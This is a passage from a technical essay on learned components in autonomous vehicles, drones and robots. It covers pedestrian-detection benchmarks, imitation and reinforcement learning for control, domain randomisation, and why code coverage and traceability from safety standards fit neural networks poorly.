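| Checkerboards | 2015 | hand-written | 18.5% | 77.5% |
| CompACT-Deep | 2015 | partly learned | 11.7% | 65.8% |
| AR-Ped | 2019 | learned | 6.5% | 48.8% |
| LSFM (corrected labels) | 2023 | learned | 0.87% | 19.5% |

Learned features took time to overtake hand-written ones. In 2014 Omran and colleagues saw "no clear evidence" that deep networks were good at learning features for this task, and some early networks scored worse than Checkerboards. Some of the early progress came from changes in training data rather than features. One hand-written detector's miss rate fell from 50 to 35 per cent when its designers trained it on Caltech images instead of an older photo collection. Hand-written features never got close to the later results. General image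 recognition followed a similar course. According to the National Academies committee, deep learning cut the error rate on the ImageNet test from 26 per cent to under 3.

The benchmark is now close to exhausted. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) presents LSFM as the first detector to beat the human baseline of 0.88 per cent. The margin is negligible, and the comparison was odd. Zhang and colleagues showed their human annotators single frames in random order, whereas a driver sees continuous motion. However, some of the annotators' boxes went into the corrected labels used for scoring, which probably makes the human result look better.

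A score below 1 per cent is also calculated without some of the pedestrians who matter most. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows a street scene from CityPersons, a newer benchmark filmed mainly in German cities, in which the "reasonable" filter drops a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The paper proposes choosing whom to count by braking distance. For a car at 30 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it uses a distance of 22 metres, made up of 12 for braking, 4 for processing time and 6 for allowances. Clearly visible pedestrians within that distance form a separate class. Scores on CityPersons are also much worse than on Caltech. The best detector in the paper's comparison, from 2022, had a miss rate of 8.7 per cent on the reasonable subset and 32.6 per cent on people more than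 35 per cent hidden.

Hartsell and colleagues' 2019 claim that data-driven techniques can make up for missing knowledge is better supported for perception than for control. Engineers had more than a decade to write features by hand, and learned features still performed better.

### Building a learned detector

The work starts with recording and labelling. Dollár and colleagues collected ten hours of video and labelled about a quarter of it, which took some 400 hours. To save effort, labellers drew a box around a person in a few frames and software filled in the frames between. People bob up and down as they walk, but the software's boxes moved smoothly, so most were slightly off. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector trained on these labels reproduced the mistake, with boxes that matched the faulty labels better than the corrected ones.

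Next comes the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. LSFM outputs, for every point in the image, a probability p that a pedestrian is centred there. Where one really is, the loss is

−(1 − p)² log p

If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.001, and if p is 0.1, it is about 1.9. The squared factor makes the network's worst mistakes dominate the loss, so thousands of easy cases don't outweigh a few hard ones. Two further terms penalise errors in the size and exact position of the box. The labels and the loss together take the place of a written specification. No term in the loss depends on whether the pedestrian is in the car's path, so an engineer who wants misses there to count for more has to build that in.

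Finally, the engineer chooses a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a detection. Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images containing 200 pedestrians, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 300 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 170 | 30 | 20 | 15% | 0.02 |

At ten images a second, the lower threshold gives three false alarms every second and the higher one gives one every five seconds. Neither rate is tolerable if each alarm triggers the brakes. The software can wait until a detection persists for, for example, 0.3 seconds, but at 50 km/h the car travels another four metres in that time. Waiting also does little to prevent false alarms from a post that resembles a person in every image.

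Real detectors differ greatly in how they respond to the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 5.6 to 10.8 per cent, or about 10,000 more missed pedestrians. ALFNet's rose from 34 to 61 per cent, so a score of 0.75 evidently means different things for the two detectors.

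A confidence threshold does not catch errors made with high confidence. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard network that classified a pug as a "swing" with 95 per cent confidence. The photograph came from a collection chosen to cause errors in such networks, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

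### What the examples leave unknown

Some things are rare in the recordings. Checkerboards gave low scores to cyclists and to people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because most people in the Caltech training images were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car.

Nine years later, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors still missed people more often when they were seen from the side. The detectors also missed more of the people with parallel legs, who are usually standing still. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors also did worse on people with straight elbows, who made up three quarters of the data. Perhaps a straight arm makes a person's outline look more like a post, though the study did not test this.

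Combinations are harder to cover in training data than single objects. If a street scene varies in ten respects (weather, clothing, posture and so on) with five possibilities for each, there are almost ten million combinations. A data set of 200,000 people can include at most about 2 per cent of them. Engineers therefore rely on the network to handle a person in a raincoat on crutches after training on raincoats and crutches separately. The network often handles such combinations correctly, but the training data alone can't show when it will fail.

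A third gap comes from spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but do not cause it. Suppose a training set contains 1,600 faint upright shapes, too blurred to identify from the outline alone:

| Location of shape | Pedestrians | Other objects | Share that are pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| Road | 50 | 150 | 25% |

A network that minimises its average loss will learn these shares as its scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports every faint shape on the pavement and none on the road. The 5 per cent of pedestrians it misses are all in the road. The training worked correctly, since location does predict the label in these data. Doubling the data in the same proportions would leave the scores unchanged. As in Young's two-region example, only data from the right place would help, which here means many more pictures of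 people standing in the road.

### Training in Los Angeles, testing in Germany

Testing detectors on a different data set from the one they were trained on shows how much they depend on the particulars of their training data. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Pedestrian Detection*, with no further training before the test. The table gives miss rates on the reasonable subsets of Caltech and CityPersons.

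| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 41.4% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 43.7% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |

BGCNet's miss rate rose tenfold when the detector was trained on images from Los Angeles and tested on images from Germany, partly because the German data set, CityPersons, is a harder test. A fairer comparison is with the same detector trained on CityPersons, whose miss rate was a little over a fifth as high. Both data sets show daytime city streets from a car, so this shift is mild compared with others a driverless car may meet.

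Hasan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to designs that suit one data set too closely. In their cleanest comparison, they trained the same network with and without adjustments for pedestrian data. When they trained on CityPersons, the adjustments cut the miss rate on that data set from 24.1 to 15.4 per cent but raised it on Caltech from 17.6 to 21.1 per cent. But when they trained on Caltech, the adjusted version did better on both data sets.

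The study holds the detector fixed and changes the data, but the two data sets differ in camera, crowding and variety of people (the Caltech set has only 1,273 distinct pedestrians), so it can't show whether a spurious cue explains the result. Testing that would require moving the same pedestrian from pavement to road while keeping everything else in the image fixed, which is feasible in a simulator.

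### Foundation models

The newest response is to train on far more than driving data. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as captioned photographs from the web, which engineers then adapt to a task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) says that driverless cars and drones increasingly use such models, and credits the models with significant advances in recognising objects and interpreting scenes. A detector trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no category for the mattress that fell off the lorry, whereas the web photographs used to train a foundation model probably include thousands of mattresses. Even if the model recognises the mattress, the planning software must still determine how to respond.

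Hasan and colleagues' experiments with smaller detectors suggest roughly how much broad training data helps. They trained Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman, a collection of 340,000 people in web images. Its miss rate on Caltech was 3.4 per cent, about half that of the version trained on Caltech itself. On CityPersons its miss rate was 15.1 per cent, worse than the 11.2 per cent for the version trained on CityPersons' own 19,000 people. The best results came from training on a broad set of images first and then on driving images from many European cities. This gave miss rates of 2.5 per cent on Caltech and 9.7 per cent on CityPersons without any training on either.

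Broader training data did not improve detection of heavily hidden pedestrians. On CityPersons, that best recipe missed 37.7 per cent of them, against 37.1 per cent for the detector trained on CityPersons alone. A person stepping out from between parked cars is heavily hidden until the last moment.

General-purpose detectors also struggle with unfamiliar viewpoints. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that YOLOv8m-Pose, a widely used detector, detected 43 per cent of the pedestrians in one scene filmed from a raised camera and 26 per cent in another. In a six-frame trial with a camera almost directly overhead, it detected 9 per cent. The people were ordinary pedestrians, and the main change was the camera angle. YOLOv8m-Pose is tiny compared with a foundation model, and a larger model may well do better.

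Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, especially under distribution shift, though they give no failure rates for foundation models. They would have conventional software check a foundation model's output rather than let the model control the machine directly. To make this possible, the output would go into an explicit description of the scene that includes a measure of uncertainty and permits "unknown" as an answer.

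### Whether more data removes the problem

Manchingal and colleagues call insufficient data, including data on rare events, the main source of uncertainty in AI. They class this uncertainty as epistemic and therefore reducible by collecting more data. Sceptics reply that new rare situations keep appearing no matter how much data people collect. Which view is right depends largely on how rare situations are distributed.

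Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once per million kilometres on average. After a million kilometres of recording, about 37 per cent of the kinds are still missing from the data. After ten million, almost certainly none are missing, so under these assumptions recording more data is enough to cover every kind.

Now suppose there is no fixed list, and the k-th most common kind of rare situation occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k². The chance that the next rare situation is of a new kind then falls only as 1/√n, where n is the distance recorded. With a hundred times as much driving, new kinds appear a tenth as often per kilometre, but the total number encountered grows tenfold, so a large fleet keeps encountering new ones.

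Real streets are probably closer to the second case, although neither calculation uses measured frequencies. The results from Hasan and colleagues also suggest that more data alone improves detection little. When they replaced CityPersons' training images with a European set containing ten times as many people, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons fell from 11.2 to 10.9 per cent, and CSP's rose. Collecting more data works well for a known gap. Engineers who know that a detector does badly on side views or footage from overhead cameras can record more of both.

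The objects that a dataset needs to cover also change over time. Dollár's team recorded part of the Caltech video in Santa Monica, where rental electric scooters first appeared in 2017, years after the filming. Labelling the remaining seven or eight hours of that video would not have added any examples of these scooters.

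## Controlling a machine with a learned component

After finding the pedestrian, the car's software must choose an action. A controller is harder to train than a detector because it works in a closed loop, where its mistakes affect the next image, while a detector's mistakes do not. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly different place, where the next image may be less like anything in the training data.

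### How much to learn

The most cautious option keeps the equation for the plant and trains a network only on the part that the equation gets wrong:

x(k+1) = f_model(x(k), u(k)) + r(x(k), u(k))

Here r is the residual, f_true − f_model. A drone's equations already cover gravity and rotor thrust, so the network only has to supply the wind forces, which it can learn from little data. The engineer can also cap r to limit the harm from a bad network output. But the correction has to fit the form of the equation. For example, a network that adds a force depending on the drone's current motion can't represent a command that takes effect one cycle late.

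The engineer can instead train a whole module, such as the detector or the path planner, and leave the others alone. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe an emergency braking system with two learned modules. One network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, turns that distance and the car's speed into a brake command. Engineers can check the estimated distance against a tape measure, which makes it much easier to find which module is at fault. But the brake controller receives nothing else from the camera, so it gets no information about a wet road even if the water is visible in the image.

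The most radical option is end-to-end learning, in which a single network maps images to steering commands. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) argued that this would eventually perform better, because engineers choose intermediate quantities such as lane markings partly for their own convenience. However, the engineer gives up most of what physics and geometry could contribute, as well as the ability to trace faults. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate the part of their network that perceives the road from the part that steers. Hartsell and colleagues (2019) described training selected components as the more common practice.

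### Imitating a driver

Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA called their system DAVE-2. It built on ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that had steered a car on public roads, and on the first DAVE, which had driven a radio-controlled car down an alley full of junk. The first DAVE crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

To train DAVE-2, the team put three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video together with the driver's steering. They stored the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road. By March 2016 they had recorded 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not favour driving straight. They then trained the network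 to reduce the squared difference between its steering command and the driver's.

With that recipe alone, the car slowly drifts off the road. At 50 km/h, a heading error of half a degree moves a car sideways by 12 centimetres a second, so it is a metre off-centre after about eight seconds. An attentive driver almost never strays that far, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of how to recover. The two outer cameras supplied some of these examples, because their images look like those from a car that has strayed to one side. Software shifted and rotated the nearest camera's image to simulate other positions and angles. The team labelled each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

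To shift an image, the software still relied on an analytical model, which assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. This distorts poles, trees and other cars. The team's driving simulator altered recorded video in the same way. A network that had learned to recognise from these distortions that its car was displaced would have done well in the simulator and worse on the road, so the road tests are the better evidence.

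In the simulator, the team counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, and assumed that each would take a human six seconds:

autonomy = 1 − (interventions × 6 s) / (total time)

On a typical drive on local roads, the real car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 16 kilometres on a divided highway without any intervention. If each intervention on the road took six seconds too, 98 per cent works out to one intervention every five minutes. This performance was impressive for a network with 250,000 adjustable numbers, but a human still had to be ready to take over at every moment.

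The news digest *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that NVIDIA's later driving model, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters, 40,000 times as many as DAVE-2. Imitation is also a standard way to train robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of robot challenges explains that a person remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and more demonstrations.

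### The underwater vehicle

The expert can also be a program, as it was for Hartsell and colleagues' underwater vehicle. In a simulator, the vehicle had to follow a pipeline along the seabed at a set distance. It had four fins, a propeller, a forward-looking camera, and sensors for speed and position. A path planner chose the heading, and a conventional controller moved the fins and propeller to follow it while keeping depth and speed constant. The controller discarded the vertical part of the heading, so in effect the planner only steered left and right.

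The network received only camera images, but it learned from an analytical planner that was given the pipe's true position. Hartsell and colleagues ran this planner twice on each of many pipe layouts, once undisturbed and once with random noise added to the vehicle's path. The noisy runs served the same purpose as DAVE-2's shifted images. The team then trained and tested several networks in turn, judging each by its heading error, how well the vehicle kept its distance from the pipe, and whether the pipe stayed in view. They chose a modified version of DAVE-2's network.

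The network provided the perception that the system lacked. It did not have to learn how the vehicle moves, because the conventional controller still handled the fins. The experiment therefore supports using a learned module to identify pipes from pixels, a task for which there is no equation, but it has little bearing on uncertainty about the plant.

Even for perception, the test was narrow, because the seabed was flat, the water clear and the pipes uniform. With only one size of pipe, a pipe's width in the image is a reliable measure of its distance. If the network learned to use that cue, it would keep the vehicle twice as far as intended from a pipe twice as thick. The vehicle also stayed at the same height above the pipe, because it travelled at a fixed depth over a flat seabed. On a slope that height would change, and the vehicle could run into the rising seabed whatever heading the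 network chose. Silt over the pipe, weed, murky water and a steady sideways current could also cause trouble. Hartsell and colleagues report no failure rate, even for the conditions they simulated.

Most of these gaps would be easy to fill in a simulator by varying the water and the pipe as well as the layout, but someone has to think of each one first.

### Trial and error in a simulator

Imitation learning needs an expert, and some tasks have no expert that is good enough. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) used it in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through a course of seven gates as fast as possible.

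The obvious reward is a short lap time, but the program would receive it only at the end of a lap, with little indication of which commands had helped. Song and colleagues instead rewarded progress at every step:

reward = ‖g − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g − p(k)‖ − 0.01‖ω(k)‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. The first two terms give the distance gained toward the gate since the last step, and the third discourages violent spinning. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10.

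Training starts with a network whose commands are useless. Many simulated drones fly at once, with some randomness in their commands. The training program then makes commands that led to high rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the drones fly again. At first nearly all of them crashed early, so Song and colleagues started them at points around the course and later in states saved from successful flights. The race-winning network took ten minutes to train on an ordinary workstation.

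Researchers call this kind of method "model-free" because the training program never uses the plant's equations directly. But the simulator consists of such equations, so a network can become very good at flying a simulated drone that differs from the real one. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, or varying the simulator's unknown parameters during training so that the network has to cope with the whole range. Song and colleagues first measured what they could, including the real drone's delay, and put it into the simulator. They then randomised two things that were hard to measure, air drag and the thrust that a given command produces, which drops as the battery's voltage sags.

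### A better objective

Song and colleagues compared the network with two forms of optimal control. Both used model predictive control, in which the software uses the equations to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first command, then plans again. One tracked the fastest trajectory, computed in advance with a set time for each point. The other, contouring control, followed a path and set the timing during the run. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs.

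| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulated, detailed aerodynamics | none, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real | none, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three designs came from the simple model, but only the network performed almost as well when the drone differed from that model. Song and colleagues tested whether this was because reinforcement learning is the better optimiser. They trained a network to track the same trajectory with the same cost function as the predictive controller. It tracked worse than the predictive controller, and both failed under detailed aerodynamics. They then trained two networks with the same learning algorithm, this time without domain randomisation, one to track the trajectory and the other to make progress through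 the gates. Under detailed aerodynamics, the tracking network failed, but the gate-progress network passed every gate.

So most of the advantage came from the objective. The fastest trajectory always uses all the available thrust. A drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up, yet the tracking controller keeps steering it toward the position planned for that moment. A network trained with the gate-progress reward doesn't have to follow a timed trajectory.

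Computation also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the objective. Planning the fastest trajectory took hours, and the predictive controller only had time to handle a simplified goal between commands. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning moves some of the computation from control time to training time. The better objective was practical because the optimisation finished before the drone took off. The textbook also notes that predictive control keeps the advantage of being able to replan for a new goal without retraining.

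The 0 per cent success rate for trajectory tracking understates how well the equations can work. In earlier work, two of Song's co-authors and a colleague set the planner's thrust limit below the drone's real limit, and tracking succeeded on every run with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The realistic choice was therefore between a 6.12-second lap with complete success and a 5.35-second lap with 85 per cent success. Robust design often gives up speed for a safety margin in this way, and a delivery company would probably choose differently from a racing team.

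With a more powerful drone, the learned controller completed all 15 laps, and a learned controller also beat three champion human pilots. In all these flights, 36 cameras around the arena measured the drone's position 400 times a second. The human pilots did not have these measurements, and a drone outdoors would not have them either.

### Better knowledge of the plant

The clearest experiment in which the gain did come from knowing the plant better involved a drone flying in wind. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the residual force, the part of the force on the drone that its equations leave out. If a 2.6-kilogram drone should accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² according to the equations but accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the residual force is 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 newtons.

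They flew the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s, and calculated the residual at 36,000 moments. Then they split the prediction in two:

residual force ≈ φ(state) × a

The network φ describes how the force depends on the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands, and it stays fixed after training. The coefficients a describe the current wind. During training, a second network predicted the wind from φ's output, and φ was penalised when the prediction was accurate, which pushed all the information about the wind into a. In flight, an adaptive controller updates only a, using both the drone's position error and the error in the predicted force. Adaptive control usually works poorly when it has to estimate many coefficients from uninformative data, but with φ already trained, there are only a few to estimate.

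The table gives the drone's mean position error, in centimetres, as it flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel. INDI and L1 are established methods that estimate the residual force directly during flight. The "no network" column gives results for O'Connell and colleagues' adaptive controller with a constant in place of φ.

| Wind | Conventional nonlinear | L1 | INDI | No network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
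| 0 m/s | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The last two columns differ only in the learned part, so comparing them shows what the training contributed. In the first two rows, where the winds were within the training range, the network cut the error by 42 and 35 per cent. In the two stronger steady winds, it cut the error by 23 and 22 per cent, so the training still helped in winds twice as strong as any in the data, but less. In the varying wind, where quick adaptation matters most, the network cut the error by 43 per cent. A network trained on flights of a different drone, about half the weight, did nearly as well as the original, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind.

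The comparison with INDI is less fair. INDI's developers had run it at 500 updates a second with sensors on the motors, while O'Connell and colleagues ran every method at 50 updates a second on standard hardware. INDI would presumably do better with the equipment it was meant for. But many drones don't have that equipment, so a learned model that makes up for cheap hardware is useful.

Learning can also save engineers' time without improving control much. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a field trial of home heating and cooling, reports that the learning controller required considerably less model-fitting work than the predictive controller.

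### A fairer comparison

By 2025 many roboticists assumed that learned controllers fly drones better than model-based ones. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, suspected that the comparisons had been unfair. Researchers typically trained the network on the exact task with a carefully designed reward, then compared it with a conventional controller tuned by hand for hovering. Some also gave the network a preview of the coming trajectory and gave the conventional controller a poorer one or none.

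Kunapuli and colleagues compared the network with a geometric controller, which calculates the acceleration the drone needs, then the tilt that would produce it, then the torque that would produce the tilt. They tuned the geometric controller's eight adjustable numbers automatically, using the same reward, trajectories and preview that the network received, and flew each controller 1,000 times in simulation. Out of a maximum reward of 15, the network averaged 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4 on an ordinary quadrotor. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm, the network averaged 13.6 and the geometric controller 13.8. The network corrected large initial errors faster but kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller's error went to zero.

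When the drone with the arm had 1.1 seconds to reach a thrown ball, the network caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37 per cent. With 2 seconds, both caught nearly all of them. The geometric controller's equations fitted this simulated drone well, so the network's advantage is unlikely to have come from better knowledge of the plant. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the geometric controller did worse because of its rigid sequence from acceleration to tilt to torque, which resembles Song and colleagues' explanation. In both explanations, performance suffered because engineers had divided the problem into convenient steps.

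The study used only simulation and doesn't repeat the earlier experiments it criticises. It still gives good reason to discount a reported improvement over a conventional controller unless the conventional controller was tuned with comparable effort.

### Domain randomisation needs a list

Robust control looks for the design with the best worst case over a declared set of parameters. Domain randomisation replaces the worst case with an average:

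max over π of [ average over θ drawn from p of R(π, θ) ]

Here π is the policy, R its total reward and θ the simulator's parameters. The engineer chooses the distribution p, which determines which parameters vary and by how much. O'Connell and colleagues remark that the resulting controller performs well on average over many conditions, whereas an adaptive controller can be precise in the current condition.

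The two methods give similar values of the gain K for the speed controller. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the K that minimises the average squared error after one cycle is about 0.71, compared with 0.8 for the robust design. With the lower gain, the least responsive car in the fleet reduces its error by 36 per cent per cycle instead of 40, but the average squared error across the fleet is slightly smaller. If the real brakes respond one cycle late, the loop with this gain is unstable for every θ above 1.4. More training would not reveal this, because the simulated brakes respond at once for every value of θ.

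Kunapuli and colleagues measured a failure of this kind. They trained one network on a drone whose motors responded instantly and without limits, and another on a drone with realistic lag and limits. They tuned two geometric controllers in the same two ways. Then they tested all four with the realistic motors:

| Controller | Motors in training or tuning | Average reward (maximum 15) | Position error |
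|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ideal | 2.9 | 86 cm |
| Network | realistic | 13.1 | 16 cm |
| Geometric | ideal | 12.7 | 23 cm |
| Geometric | realistic | 12.6 | 18 cm |

The first network had probably learned to switch the motors between extremes, which works only if they respond instantly. The geometric controller had too few adjustable parameters to exploit the flaw in the simulator, so its performance barely dropped. Because the network was more flexible, it performed best of the four when the simulator was accurate, but by far the worst when the simulator was wrong.

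This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose network coped with aerodynamics absent from its training. The difference probably comes from what each simulator already included. Song and colleagues had measured the delay and included it, and their network sent commands to a fast conventional controller that handled the motors. Randomisation itself made a modest difference in Kunapuli and colleagues' tests. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and thrust during training reduced the network's position error from 12.4 centimetres to 11.9 with a 20 per cent range and 11.3 with a 40 per cent range.

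The emergency braking system shows how easily a list can omit something important. Karsai and colleagues varied the starting speed from 90 to 100 km/h and the rain from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. But the rain changed only the images, not the road's friction, so a controller trained this way gets no practice on slippery roads. To stop from 100 km/h in the roughly 98 metres available, a car needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.4. At 0.3 it needs 131 metres.

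*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) reports the same dependence on the model in physical experiments. Controllers trained on an accurate model tolerated disturbances and small mismatches, while those trained on a poor model performed well in simulation but failed on the real equipment. Engineers who use reinforcement learning therefore still have to list what is unknown. Reinforcement learning makes a long list easier to handle, since a simulator can vary fifty parameters at once, while a robust design by hand might handle a few.

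### Robots in late 2026

The most capable learned controllers now start from broad training data rather than from a simulator of one machine. Google DeepMind released such a model for robots on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* had described robots running the previous version as still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, success rates rose between the earlier baseline and the new model from 0 to 93 per cent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

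DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in sorted containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 per cent success rate. Even this system has modules, with one model tracking the workflow and another moving the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

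The value of such a division is clearer with general-purpose language models. Anthropic found in 2026 that these models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. Newer models had clearly improved, but frontier models still could not control a humanoid without such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, points to the long delay between a language model's commands and to lower reliability than that of established robotic systems.

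At a 96 per cent success rate, a robot that fills 500 containers a day gets 20 wrong. That may be acceptable in a factory, where staff can correct a misplaced bracket, but the same rate would be unacceptable for emergency braking. DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials on the Mercedes lines, so the 96 per cent could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or 2,400 in 2,500.

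## Setting requirements and estimating the failure rate from tests

Whether a 96 per cent success rate is good enough depends on the requirement. With conventional safety software, engineers write the requirements before the code and spend much of the project checking the code against them. A learned component gives them far less to check, so they have to rely more on counting failures in tests.

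### From a requirement to a line of code

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and carmakers follow ISO 26262. Both grade software by the harm its failure could do and ask for more checking at the higher grades. For an emergency brake, one requirement might be that the car brakes fully if it is moving and an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance. A programmer turns this into:

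if distance < stopping_distance and speed > 0, brake fully

An engineer then records which requirement the line of code implements and which tests check it. This record, called traceability, lets engineers find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that implements no requirement. Someone has to justify or delete that code.

Next, the engineers run the tests and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. The weakest measure counts executed statements, so one test in which the car brakes is enough. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: a near obstacle with the car moving, a near obstacle with the car stationary, and a distant obstacle with the car moving. DO-178C requires this coverage for software whose failure could be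 catastrophic, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at its top grade.

Full coverage doesn't show that the code is correct. If the programmer used the wrong formula for the stopping distance, all three tests could still pass. But low coverage does show that the tests never ran some of the code, which is useful to know because different behaviours in hand-written software mostly depend on different lines.

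### The same checks on a neural network

The code that runs a trained network is short and repetitive. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and typically replaces a negative result with zero. One image is normally enough to execute all of this code, even if the weights are random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give 100 per cent coverage.

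Traceability fails for the same reason. Engineers can trace the multiplication code to a requirement that it multiply correctly, but what the network detects depends on the weights. DAVE-2, the network that steered NVIDIA's test car, had 250,000 weights, and engineers cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing aerospace standards suit machine learning and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, found that traditional methods alone could not provide enough confidence.

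Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Full coverage can still miss important combinations of active neurons. Suppose one neuron is active for upright shapes and another for road surfaces. A picture of a person on the pavement activates the first, and a picture of an empty road activates the second. These two tests cover both neurons, but neither shows a person standing in the road. Testing every combination is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns.

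Experiments reported in a 2020 paper by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, also cast doubt on neuron coverage. When they generated tests to raise it, higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more lopsided spread of predictions. A neuron, unlike a line of code, doesn't correspond to anything an engineer intended, so activating it gives little evidence about whether the network works correctly.

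### Training examples as a specification

The National Academies committee says that a conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Taken literally, this is a poor specification, because engineers need to judge outputs for inputs that nobody has tried, and the examples specify outputs only for the inputs they contain. If the labels are wrong, the specification is wrong too, so the pedestrian detectors that reproduced the misplaced boxes in the Caltech data were, in this sense, meeting their specification.

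More usefully, the committee wants engineers to specify how many data examples a component needs and in which respects they must vary. This specification, a stated operational design domain and a set of scenario tests together cover much of what written requirements used to cover.

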